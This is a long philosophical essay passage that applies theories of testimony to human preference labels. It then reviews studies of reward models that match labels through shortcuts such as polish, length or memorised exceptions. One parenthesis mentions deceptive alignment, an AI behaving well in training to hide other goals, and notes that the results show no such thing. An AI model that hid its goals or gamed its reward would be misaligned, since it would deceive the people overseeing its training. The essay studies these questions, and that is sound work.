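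Lackey's best-known objection to the necessity claim is a case called Creationist Teacher, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella teaches fourth grade and believes in creationism on faith. She accepts that the scientific evidence is against it, and she thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports. So she prepares reliable notes from reliable library sources and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her and seem to know that this is true, but Stella doesn't know it because she doesn't believe it.

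A rater could easily be in Stella's position. Suppose she is sure that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes summer, but her instructions tell her to judge factual answers by an encyclopedia. She looks it up and picks B, the answer it supports, but her belief doesn't change. Her label seems just as good as one from a rater who believes B. Raters are paid to follow someone else's instructions, so their labels may fairly often differ from their beliefs.

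Faulkner replies that Stella only passes on what others know. Biologists know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the pupils' knowledge comes from them through her. This is the weaker version of the necessity claim, and refuting it takes a chain in which nobody knows. Carter and Nickel first try a case with a creationist post-doc called Bella, who finds fossils that prove the claim about *Homo erectus* by scientific standards and writes a report that she doesn't believe. She shows it only to Stella, who teaches its conclusion.

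They consider three objections to this case. The first is that the claim about *Homo erectus* is in every introductory textbook, so Stella must already have it from people who know. Second, Robert Audi poses a dilemma. If the pupils rely only on Stella's word, they don't know, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If they also rely on a belief that the school teaches only truths, they may know, but not purely by testimony. Third, Sebastian Kletzl compares Stella to a lecturer on one of Plato's dialogues who often leaves out "according to the dialogue". On his reading, Stella is really asserting that scientists say humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and she knows that.

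Carter and Nickel designed their main case, Grant Scholars, to avoid all three. A theory predicts a particle that nobody has observed, and observing it would be compelling evidence against a religious doctrine. A religious foundation gives generous, unconditional grants to three brilliant physicists who all believe the doctrine. One of them tries to show that the particle doesn't appear, but observes it and submits the result to *Nature*. The other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the finding. None of the three believes the finding. Stella, who now teaches an optional physics course at a high school, doesn't believe it either, but she teaches it, and her students come to know that the particle exists.

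The result is too new for Stella to have learned it from an ordinary textbook, and she chose to include it, so she isn't just saying what the school requires. Carter and Nickel add that if relying on a school's standards kept a belief from being testimonial, hardly any classroom knowledge would count. Against Kletzl, they point out that students in a science class take their teacher to be stating facts, and that Stella does nothing to correct them. Even if she meant "according to these physicists, the particle exists", she wouldn't know that, because the physicists don't think it exists.

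Burge responded to cases of this kind by attributing the knowledge to the chain as a whole rather than to individuals. He points out that even when nobody has full control of a long mathematical proof, the people who produced it have the knowledge collectively. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic unless there is an independent reason to insist that the chain contains knowledge. They note that we learn from instruments that report their readings in words, and we don't insist that the instruments know anything.

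Burge's suggestion seems plausible for some kinds of labelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a United Nations commission that reports on population trends across the Americas. Different members work out the trends in different regions, so before the report appears no single member has grounds for its overall claim. Similarly, one rater might check what answer B says about axial tilt while another checks what it says about January. Neither knows that B is right on both points, but the developer can learn it from their combined work. This works only because someone divided the task so that the parts add up, whereas forty raters who each have a vague feeling about the whole answer don't collectively know anything about the seasons.

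Stella and the physicists have an excellent method but lack the belief, so these cases suggest that a missing belief does no harm. They give no reason to think the same of a missing method, so they don't vindicate labels from raters who were right by luck, such as the rater who picked B for its modesty, who has the belief but lacks a good method.

A courtroom case that Carter and Nickel adapt from *The Brothers Karamazov* is closer to what many raters do. Katerina doesn't believe that her fiancé Dmitri killed his father, even when she considers all the evidence together. When asked whether the evidence suggests that he did, she says yes, because she can see that the court will conclude this. A newly arrived visitor learns from her answer that the evidence suggests Dmitri's guilt. A rater who picks B only because she expects an expert reviewer to pick it is similar. Her label is informative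 because the reviewer's judgment, which she is predicting, is a good standard. The rater who picks A because she knows the designers believe in the distance theory is also predicting someone else's judgment, but in her case it is a bad standard.

### Unreliable channels and conflicting grounds

The sufficiency claim has problems too. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, discusses Christopher Peacocke's case of Mary, who sometimes checks for rain by looking out of the window and sometimes by consulting an astrological table with the drapes closed. Today she sees rain through the window and tells you on the phone. She knows that it's raining, but you don't come to know it from her, because she could just as easily have told you so based on the table.

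Imagine a rater who looks up the facts for half her pairs and goes by tone for the rest. If she happens to look up the causes of summer, she knows that B is better. But across conflict pairs her labels are right only half the time, and nothing about this label shows the developer which method she used. (Lackey has another objection to sufficiency, about a hearer who would believe his friend no matter what, but it has more to do with defeat.)

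A hearer can also be lucky in whom he asks. Graham uses a case of Lackey's in which Pierre arrives in Chicago and asks the nearest passerby, Zoe, for directions. Zoe knows the way and would not say anything false, but everyone else in that part of the city is a liar or incompetent. Graham agrees with Lackey that Pierre doesn't come to know the way, because he could easily have asked someone else.

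A careful rater in a careless pool is like Zoe. If one rater in ten knows about axial tilt and the other nine pick a wrong answer because it sounds surer, a label drawn at random is right 10% of the time. Pooling the labels favours the wrong answer, so the one rater's knowledge doesn't reach anyone.

Graham concludes that testimonial knowledge requires a safe basis, meaning that the hearer would not easily be mistaken when forming beliefs in that way. For a developer who relies on labels, the relevant way is accepting labels from this pool of raters on this sort of pair, so what one exceptional rater knows makes little difference to whether the basis is safe.

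Nick Leonard raises a problem for the inheritance view in *The Transmission View of Testimony and the Problem of Conflicting Justification* (2018). In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, two detectives are investigating the theft of curry from a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph stole it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief, and you seem justified in believing it. But if you inherited their evidence, you would have a strong case against both Steph and Seth, which doesn't support the belief that there was only one thief.

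The same thing could happen with labels. Suppose two raters compare two short biographies and agree that the first contains two errors. One rater has excellent evidence that the second biography gets only the date of birth wrong. The other has excellent evidence that it gets only the place of birth wrong. Both pick the second biography because each thinks it has only one error. Their combined evidence suggests that it also has two errors, and so doesn't favour either biography. The developer, who sees the two votes but not the reasons for them, still seems entitled to treat the votes as support for the second biography.

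Conflicting grounds don't always cause this problem. One rater might reject answer A because she has read that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, while another rejects it because he concluded from a simplified diagram that the orbit is a perfect circle. They can't both be right about the orbit, but A is wrong either way.

The developer's justification in the case of the biographies does seem fragile, as a defender of the inheritance view could point out, since she would lose it if she learned the raters' reasons. But this suggests that until then something other than those reasons was supporting her belief, most likely the agreement of two people who usually get such things right. Stephen Wright defends a qualified inheritance view that can allow for this, on which a hearer sometimes has the speaker's evidence and sometimes has justification of another kind. Labels come without the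 raters' reasons, so the justification for believing them would have to be mostly of the other kind.

### Judging the label instead of the rater

Lackey concludes that we learn from speakers' words and not from their beliefs. On her view, learning depends on the statement's reliability, and a competent speaker can make reliable statements without believing them. Stella's pupils know because she would not have made the claim about *Homo erectus* unless it were well supported.

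In her most extreme example, which Graham also uses, a brain lesion compels Bertha to lie about the wild animals she sees, so that she calls every deer a horse and every horse a deer. A surgeon who can't remove the lesion secretly adds another, which makes Bertha believe she sees a horse whenever she sees a deer. Her beliefs about these animals are now false, but because she also lies about them consistently, what she says is nearly always true. When she tells Henry there is a deer on the trail, he comes to know it. A rater would produce good labels in much the same way if she misread her instructions and tried to pick the worse answer on a screen that had accidentally swapped the two buttons.

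Graham thinks a hearer can gain knowledge even when the statement is wrong, if the hearer's interpretation makes up for the error. He imagines Alan, who lives in Malibu, sees colours inverted and also has their names inverted. The blue sky looks yellow to Alan, and he calls it "blue", by which he means yellow. His friend Eddie in Chicago takes him to mean blue, and so comes to know the colour of the sky in Malibu.

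Developers may misinterpret raters in a similar way. A rater might choose an answer to say that she enjoyed it more, and the developer might take her to mean that it is more accurate. This mistake would be harmless on questions where raters reliably enjoy the more accurate answer, but often harmful on conflict pairs. Coyne suspects that datasets mix several kinds of judgment, which suggests that developers can't assume the mistake is harmless.

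On Lackey's account, the rater's state of mind matters only insofar as it affects the labels. Sanford Goldberg, in *Relying on Others* (2010), gives the speaker a larger role. He compares two cases in which Fred, whom Wilma knows to be highly reliable, tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first, Fred knows this. In the second, he makes it up, which he has never done before, and it happens to be true. Wilma is equally careful and Fred seems equally sincere in both cases, but she appears to know where Barney was only in the first. Goldberg infers that the reliability of her belief depends partly on what went on in Fred's mind.

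On Goldberg's view, two identical labels can support beliefs that differ in reliability. Suppose a rater who normally checks her facts is in a hurry before lunch, clicks on B without reading it, and happens to be right. The developer couldn't discover from the label that the rater hadn't checked. But if the developer believes that B is better because of that label, Goldberg would count the belief as less reliable than if the rater had checked. Lackey would presumably agree about this label, because a random click doesn't reliably indicate anything. They disagree more about what to investigate. A developer who follows Lackey could measure how often the labels are correct, whereas Goldberg gives the developer a reason to find out how the raters produced them.

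Both approaches have to specify which reliability counts, since a rater's reliability on a whole dataset can differ from her reliability on its conflict pairs. The view that reliability alone determines justification also faces an objection. Suppose Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that traffic is bad on one road, and Umar, who is unreliable, tells you that another road is clear. On this view, you are justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, which seems odd, since you have no reason to trust one over the other.

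A developer who buys labels from two firms and knows nothing about either would be in the same situation. It seems wrong to say that she is justified in trusting one batch and not the other, but much less wrong to say that one batch will train a better reward model. Reliability seems to be the right standard for a model, but only part of the standard for a person who forms beliefs based on its output.

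### Does a label tell anyone anything?

All these accounts start from someone saying something, and it is doubtful that raters do. Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate. He takes this as a reason to doubt that AI systems can testify, and proposes that epistemologists model them *as if* they were human testifiers when the comparison is useful. A rater is a person and has intentions, but her click asserts very little. It means that response B is better, without specifying whether it is more accurate, more helpful or more pleasant. It comes without reasons, and it goes into a file that a training program will read.

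This matters most on the assurance view, which Richard Moran, Edward Hinchman and others defend. They hold that a hearer's justification comes at least partly from the speaker's assurance that what she says is true. In Hinchman's definition, a speaker who tells someone something intends him to gain a reason to believe it by recognizing her intention. So nobody can give an assurance by accident, whereas a fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it.

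Labels don't fit this description. A reward model doesn't recognize intentions, at least in the way Hinchman requires. The developer might recognize one, but the rater doesn't know her and may have intended only to finish the task. Moran and Benjamin McMyler add that a hearer who accepts an assurance gains a right to complain if it is false. A developer can complain about a rater who clicks at random, but her complaint is that he didn't do the job she paid him for. If he did the job carefully and got summer wrong, it isn't clear that he has broken any promise to her. The assurance view therefore excludes labels, however much the rater knew.

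That exclusion may not put the developer at much of a disadvantage. In a case Lackey raises as an objection, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Only you have received your friend's assurance. Yet if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is equally good at judging what people say, her belief seems no worse than yours. If eavesdroppers can learn just as well without an assurance, developers can too.

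A developer can also use labels without treating them as anyone's word. Graham distinguishes relying on a speaker from treating what she says as a natural sign. In an example he takes from Goldberg, Susan knows that her patient Phillip is in a good mood only when the sun is out. When he arrives in a good mood and remarks on the sunshine, she believes him because of his mood. Her knowledge that it is sunny is first-hand, because it rests on what she has learned about Phillip. Similarly, a developer who has compared labels with known answers and found that they match 80% of the time has her own grounds for relying on the labels, so no warrant needs to transmit from the raters.

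Reductionists hold that all testimony works more or less like this. They require the hearer to have positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and some, such as Fricker, require those reasons to concern this speaker on this occasion. One argument for the stricter requirement is that reliability varies greatly with the subject. Most people are very reliable about what music they like but less reliable about politics. The reliability of labels varies in the same way, so a good record on simple factual questions doesn't show that raters can be trusted on conflict pairs.

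### Relays and instruments

If a label isn't quite testimony, it might still be part of a chain that carries testimony. In an example from Carter and Nickel, Rupert has laryngitis and a broken internet connection, so his eight-year-old son Ian calls the provider. Ian repeats the provider's instructions word for word without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the problem. Ian hasn't testified, since he acted more like an answering machine, but he has helped his father learn something.

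The file that stores the labels is like Ian, because it preserves each choice exactly and adds nothing. A reward model, after training on a few thousand pairs, produces verdicts on pairs that no rater has ever seen. If Ian had listened to a hundred calls about other people's routers and then suggested a repair for his father's, Rupert would want to know how well Ian had generalized from those calls. Even if every label passed on knowledge perfectly, that knowledge would be about the pair the rater saw. Nobody has testified to the verdict on a new pair, because it is a different proposition.

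A rater's label therefore seems more like an instrument reading than like testimony. Ernest Sosa, in *Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial*, argues that instruments and testimony give us the same kind of justification, because both justify beliefs through the reliability of the source. If he is right, it hardly matters whether labelling counts as testimony. One could object that some attitudes make sense towards people but not towards instruments. We could reasonably feel let down by a rater who clicked at random, but not by a thermometer. That may show that testimony involves something more than reliability, but it doesn't show that labels involve it too, and they seem to lack most of what is distinctive about one person telling another something.

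But a reward model isn't a typical instrument either. In *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks what justifies scientists in relying on deep learning, the family of methods that includes reward models. Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, for example, a particle of radiation sets off a cascade of electrons in a tube of gas. People can trust such instruments without understanding them, as early astronomers trusted their telescopes, if they have good reason to think that a physical process connects the readings to the world. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on known principles that people can examine and justify.

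Duede argues that deep learning models belong to neither group. No direct causal process links their output to what it is about, and nobody can yet state the principles that a trained model follows. He thinks they don't resemble human experts either. A physicist can believe a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because there is a proof someone can check. Duede quotes John Hardwig's remark that the "chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", which for Hardwig means with a person who has the evidence. If a trained model has anything like reasons, we can't evaluate them the way we can check a proof.

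He thinks a good record on test data isn't enough by itself, because models that perform equally well in testing can behave very differently in use. In his view, scientists can still be justified in relying on deep learning, but the justification is of a new kind and will come partly from observing and experimenting on the models themselves. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to similar worries raised by Inkeri Koskinen, argues that there is nothing new here for social epistemology. It uses the example of AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein structures, to argue that relying on an opaque system doesn't require trust.

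Scientists can compare some predicted protein structures with structures determined in the laboratory. The developer of a reward model can do something similar for questions with known answers, but for the rest she compares the model with the raters. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes a growing class of measuring instruments that learn from data how to map what they detect onto the quantity of interest, instead of using a fixed, physically motivated formula. Reward models are a bit like these instruments, with people's choices as their data.

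We can therefore compare training on labels to calibration. If a technician calibrates new thermometers against an old one that reads two degrees high, they will all read two degrees high. Errors that raters share carry over to the reward model in the same way. The old thermometer has no grounds for its readings, yet its accuracy or inaccuracy still carries over to the new ones. Raters do have grounds for their labels, but if training works like calibration, those grounds affect the reward model only through the labels.

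### Raters who were right on poor grounds

Suppose a developer's raters always pick the more modest answer only because they like modesty, and the modest answer is usually correct. Such raters would be right about 70% of the time when choosing between a cautious and an assertive output of which only one was accurate, by the earlier estimate from Hosking and colleagues' error rates.

These raters don't know which answers are correct, so on the transmission view nobody can come to know it from their labels. The weaker version of the view gives the same result, since nobody earlier in the chain knew either. On the inheritance view, the developer's belief that an answer is correct would rest on the answer's modesty. That might give the belief some support if the raters had noticed that modest answers tend to be right. If they just liked modesty, they had no evidence about correctness for anyone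 to inherit. The assurance view doesn't cover the labels, whatever grounds the raters had.

Lackey's account is more favorable to the label, because a label that is right 70% of the time is some indication of the truth, whatever the rater was thinking. That indication still seems too weak for knowledge. On Graham's account, the basis is plainly unsafe, since a developer who relied on the labels would be wrong about three pairs in ten. On Goldberg's account, the relevant process is the rater's preference for modest answers, which is only as reliable as the link between modesty and accuracy in those answers. A reductionist developer who has measured the 70% has her own reason to use the labels, but she has reason to measure again whenever the source of the answers changes.

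These differences are harder to defend when applied to the reward model. Imagine two developers who collect labels on the same ten thousand pairs. One hires experts who check every fact, and the other hires people who like modest answers. By coincidence, the modest answer is the correct one in every pair, so the two sets of labels are identical. If the developers start from the same language model and train it in exactly the same way, they will get identical reward models, which agree on the score of every possible answer.

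This resembles Goldberg's pair of cases, with a reward model in Wilma's place. Someone who holds the transmission or inheritance view could insist that only the first developer's model has warranted verdicts, just as only one of the two Wilmas knows where Barney is. But the two models will be right and wrong about the same future pairs, so if their verdicts differ in warrant, the difference can't be in the models' reliability. The first developer does have one advantage, because she can go back to her experts. If they were shown a pair in which the confident answer is correct, they would pick it, and the other raters would not. The original labels don't reveal this difference because the experts were never shown such a pair.

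## Does the reward model take over the raters' reasons or only their choices?

Raters with good reasons for their choices can train a reward model that ignores those reasons. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They check the facts and always pick the correct answer, which is also the more polished one in 90 of the pairs. A reward model that scores answers by polish alone will agree with 90 of their labels. So will a model that judges correctness but gets ten of the pairs wrong. In a similar example from *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, the winning answer is longer in 80% of pairs, so a model can reach 80% accuracy by measuring only length. *RRM* argues that ordinary training can't always distinguish a preference that depends on a feature like length from one that doesn't.

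A developer who looks only at overall agreement can't tell which of the two models she has, but they make different mistakes. The model that goes by polish gets all ten conflict pairs wrong, while the one that judges correctness gets about one of them wrong, if it errs equally often on both kinds of pair. On new data in which the more polished answer is correct only half the time, the first model would be right 50% of the time and the second still 90%.

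The ten conflict pairs push the model towards correctness over polish, provided that it can recognise correct answers. As with any 90% majority, a model that uses polish alone does best with a score gap of about 2.20, here in favour of the more polished answer, which gives an average loss of about 0.33. A model that always recognised the correct answer could match all 100 labels and bring its loss close to zero. If the model can't recognise correct answers, or if polish is much easier to learn, it can lower its loss by memorising the conflict pairs. It would then match all 100 labels but still score new pairs by polish.

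Even the model that goes by polish gets something of epistemic value from careful raters, because their labels are evidence about how well polish predicts correctness. These raters checked the facts, and their labels show that polish and correctness go together in 90% of such pairs. Someone who knew only this about a new pair would be justified in betting on the more polished answer. If polished answers had usually been wrong, these labels would have shown that too, whereas labels from people who simply like polish would not. But the evidence holds only while new pairs resemble the old ones, and the model can't recognise the exceptions as the raters could. It is in much the same position as the rater who knew about axial tilt but chose the longer answer, because its verdict doesn't rest on the grounds for a better verdict that the labels contained.

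### Comparing reasons as well as verdicts

An ordinary reward model outputs only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict, and the reasons in that assessment are one way to find out what the verdict is based on. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such reasons with those of human raters.

The researchers sampled 250 examples from each domain of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert raters explained their preferences. The domains include general conversation and code. They had GPT-5 split every explanation into "atomic" reasons that each make a single point, keep those that cite something concrete in the answers, and drop duplicates and general expressions of taste. They checked 93 of the results by hand and kept only examples with three to seven reasons.

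Each model in the test had to list five reasons, the most important first, and then give its verdict. Another language model compared the human reasons with the reasons on this list and gave each possible match a score between 0 and 1. A human reason scored 0 if the list missed it, contradicted it or made the point only in general terms. Each reason could count towards one match at most, so that a single vague remark couldn't match several human reasons at once. The researchers took the set of matches with the highest total and defined rationale consistency as

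RC = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / n_k)

where N is the number of examples, n_k is the number of human reasons in example k, and S_k is the highest total for that example. If the raters gave four reasons and a model fully matches one and half-matches another, the example contributes 1.5/4, or 0.375.

One example is a request for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". The raters preferred answer B. They objected that answer A never mentions the name "Tips", uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters. They also noted, as a point against B, that it leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked B. o3's reasons matched three of the raters' four, including the length of A's ads and the missing name. o3-mini cited B's emoji, its clear layout and its "Under 100 Characters" label, without checking the ads' actual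 length, and none of these reasons matched the raters'.

Across 19 models, agreement with the raters' choices and agreement with their reasons generally rose together, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini picked the preferred answer about as often as o3, yet its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro differed in a similar way. Even the best models reached only about 0.4, which means that they recovered roughly two in five of the raters' reasons. (Wang and colleagues call a right choice for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere, that term usually refers to an AI system that behaves well in training in order to hide different goals, and nothing in these results suggests that.)

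It's hard to say how bad a score of 0.4 is, because a model that gives five reasons can recover at most five from a list of seven, and two careful raters might also explain the same choice differently. The ranking of the models seems more reliable than the 0.4 figure. The scores hardly changed when a different language model did the matching, and the ranking was similar (rank correlation 0.85) on 207 creative-writing examples from another group of raters.

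### Rewarding a model for its reasons

If labels alone don't convey the raters' reasons, developers could train on the reasons too. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, tried this with two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open language models. In one version of the training, the model received a reward whenever its verdict agreed with the raters' verdict. In the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well the model's reasons matched the raters' reasons, so a right verdict with no matching reasons received nothing.

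The score for reasons, known as average precision, gives more credit for matches near the top of the model's list. For each matching reason, it takes the share of reasons up to that point that match. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons. If the raters gave four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match, the model scores (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its third and fourth reasons matched instead, it would score (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or about 0.21.

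During training, both versions became about equally good at picking the raters' preferred answer, but their reasons diverged. Rationale consistency began at 0.25, fell to 0.21 with the reward for verdicts alone, and rose to 0.37 with the combined reward. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the reward for verdicts alone and fell almost to zero under the combined reward. So training on choices alone failed to pass on the raters' reasons and eroded some that the model already shared with them. Wang and colleagues think this happened because careful checking takes effort and earned hardly any extra reward.

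The improvement carried over only weakly to creative writing, where rationale consistency rose from 0.24 to 0.25 with the combined reward but fell to 0.17 with the reward for verdicts alone.

The combined reward also produced more accurate verdicts than training on verdicts alone. The larger model's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences in content despite differences in style, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which emphasises knowledge and reasoning. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench. These benchmarks score only the verdict, so learning to write better explanations would not necessarily have improved the results. But a list of reasons contains far more information than a single choice, and some of the gain may come from that extra information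 even if the model's verdicts do not rest on the same grounds as the raters'.

### Right verdicts with wrong justifications

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, used a blunter measure, which they call spurious correctness. Among the verdicts that agree with the label, it is the share whose justification misses the real reason for the preference:

S-Corr = (right verdicts with a wrong justification) / (all right verdicts)

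In one illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and the other is a clinical remark about the amygdala. The reward model correctly ranks the sympathetic answer higher, but the justification it generates is that this answer uses a bulleted list.

They compared two generative reward models that seem equally good by the usual standard. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B (no relation to the paper mentioned earlier) agreed with 74.7% of labels and Qwen3-14B with 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's right verdicts had a wrong justification, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. They then trained copies of the same policy against each model. Rewards rose steadily in both cases, but on outside tests of mathematics, code and general helpfulness, the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving while the other got much worse.

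Like Wang and colleagues, they also trained reward models either on verdicts alone or on verdicts and justifications together. They then used each reward model to train a policy, whose average score on eight tests had started at 53.9:

| Reward model | Agreement with labels on HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts with a wrong justification | Policy's average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
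| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on both | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on both | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training the larger model on verdicts alone made it agree with more labels but for worse reasons, and the policy hardly benefited. Across seven reward models (these six and RRM-32B), the policy's score correlated at 0.37 with agreement on HelpSteer3 and at 0.95 with the share of all verdicts that were both right and properly justified. The difference is large, but there are only seven models, and six of them derive from just two language models.

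The justifications in this study also have a doubtful connection to the raters. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference justifications and judged whether the models' justifications matched them. For HelpSteer3, it could summarise what the raters had written. The other two benchmarks contain only labels, so the researchers showed Gemini-3-Pro which answer had won and had it explain why. Its explanation gives a reason the rater might have had. If she actually picked the answer for its tone, a model justification that matches the explanation is better than her reason, or at least sounds better.

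Gemini-3-Pro itself, unsurprisingly, almost never failed to match, with rates of spurious correctness between 1.6% and 5.6%. Lai and colleagues accept that a preference can have several valid justifications, but they point out that other strong models also rarely failed, including GPT-5 in its thinking mode, with rates between 3.4% and 11.7%. They take this to show that the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective. This could be right, although models trained on much the same text may also tend to produce similar justifications. These low rates are compatible with the ceiling near 0.4 because the two studies measured different things. Lai and colleagues asked whether a justification captures the core of the reference, whereas Wang and colleagues counted how many of the raters' separate points it recovers.

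### Do the stated reasons do any work?

Both measures assess what a model writes, but its verdict may depend on a reason other than the one it writes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning often justifies a biased decision after the fact. In one of their experiments, they rewarded the model for its reasons alone. It then gave verdicts inconsistent with those reasons, so in that model, at least, the written reasons did not determine the verdict.

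The combined reward removes the incentive for this sort of mismatch, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from the reasons. A model could pick the more polished answer and then write whatever a careful rater would say in its favour. In the 90 pairs where the more polished answer was also correct, this strategy could earn the full reward.

An experiment can test whether a model's stated reason affects its preference. If the model's explanation for preferring B is that A's ads exceed 100 characters, a researcher can shorten A's ads to 99 characters, change nothing else, and see whether the preference weakens. If it doesn't, the stated reason didn't affect the preference. Adding and removing B's emoji would similarly test a reason missing from the explanation.

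The same doubt applies to human raters. Hosking and colleagues' raters marked off-topic answers down for inaccuracy as well as irrelevance. Raters like these might sincerely cite factual errors that had nothing to do with their choice. In HelpSteer3, GPT-5 removed the vaguest remarks from the raters' explanations, which may make the raters look more attentive to evidence than they were. The reasons a model can learn from this data are the ones the raters stated, after some editing.

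The raters' reasons may also be bad. In the example about ads, they treated "Tips" as the name of a product. But the user may have wanted ads that gave the tip to play your game in advance. On that reading, A did nothing wrong by leaving the word out, and B misunderstood the request. The prompt also doesn't specify what the limit of 100 applies to. If the raters misread the prompt, o3 scored well partly by misreading it in the same way, and a model that understood the user better would have scored worse.

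The explanations can also contain factual mistakes. A rater who prefers answer A about the cause of summer might explain that A correctly attributes it to the Earth's distance from the Sun. This explanation is specific and cites the answer's content, so it would probably survive a filter that removes vague remarks. A model trained to match it would then be rewarded for reproducing a false reason as well as a false verdict. Training on rationales can therefore bring a reward model closer to its raters' reasoning, but this helps only if the reasoning is good. When it is, rationales have a clear advantage over labels, because even a few explained comparisons can show that the raters were checking facts rather than admiring the prose.

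### What the scores respond to

Many reward models don't state reasons, so researchers have to find out what their verdicts are based on by looking at how scores vary with the answers. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this with two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three datasets for tasks such as summarising text, and the other on those datasets plus HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

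In one study, GPT-4 Turbo marked the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were qualities that the dataset is meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. A regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score for an answer when the others stayed the same. Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal, and afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. In this case, the raters' labels moved the scores towards harmlessness, which the raters were supposed to judge, and reduced the effect of eloquence without removing it.

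A regression can't establish that eloquence itself raises the score, since eloquence may accompany something else that does. So the researchers also had a language model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different style with the same meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positivity had a statistically significant effect. If the rewriting made the raters' preferred answer less positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the other answer rose by about 13%. Changes in eloquence had no clear effect, which is a reason for caution about the figure of 0.81.

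Even after training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the dataset's pairs. It may still have learned the raters' reasons, because the two answers in many of these pairs were hard to tell apart and some of the labels may have been wrong. Where both reward models disagreed with the raters and GPT-4 Turbo's feature markings favoured one answer, the markings favoured the raters' choice only 34% of the time. These results come from models with 435 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Revel and colleagues found that some of the markings changed when another language model made them.

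### Rules and remembered exceptions

The model in the opening example could match all 100 labels by combining a rule about polish with ten memorised exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found something similar in models trained on real preferences. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different selections from a dataset, in such a way that each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times. They then measured how much more probability the model gave to the rater's choice when it had trained on the pair:

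memorisation = (average probability when the pair was in training) − (average probability when it was not)

If a model gives a label a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.85 when not, it has mostly learned something general that covers the case. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, it has learned the label for that pair but would have predicted the opposite without that training. The researchers annotated the answers for 84 features, such as complexity, politeness and compliance with the request, and used these features and information about raters and conversations to predict the results.

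Length and complexity affected the reward model's verdicts more on pairs it hadn't seen than on pairs it had. It generalised easily to cases where the rater chose the longer or more complex answer, but had to memorise the cases where the rater chose the simpler one. Some of those simpler answers were a single word long. It treated refusals in much the same way, predicting that raters would prefer the answer that complied with the request and memorising the exceptions. A brief answer or a refusal can be right for a particular prompt. The raters who chose one may have understood why, but the model seems to have stored their choice without the reason.

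Some of the cues the reward model learned were accidents of how the data was produced. The answers in PRISM come from 21 language models, and the most important influence on memorisation was which model had written the answers. The reward model was not given this information, but it apparently picked up each model's style and learned which styles people tend to prefer. This is like judging an article by the newspaper it appears in, which can be sensible as long as the newspapers stay the same. The raters were probably not doing this, since they were comparing what the answers said.

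When a rater strongly preferred one answer, seeing the pair in training also made the model much more confident, but on unseen pairs strong preferences were hardly easier to predict than weak ones. Ideally, the model would use general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the subtle ones. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that it memorises easy pairs because widening the score gap on them is a safe way to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss.

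These findings are associations, mainly from a model with about a billion parameters, though a larger model from the same family gave similar results. They show why high agreement on training data is weak evidence about the basis for a model's verdicts, since its verdicts on familiar pairs can have a different basis from its verdicts on new ones.

### When the labels are about correctness

Reward models may learn shortcuts even if every label records whether an answer is correct. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined mathematics reward models of roughly this kind, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They removed or altered parts of the input and observed the effect on the scores.

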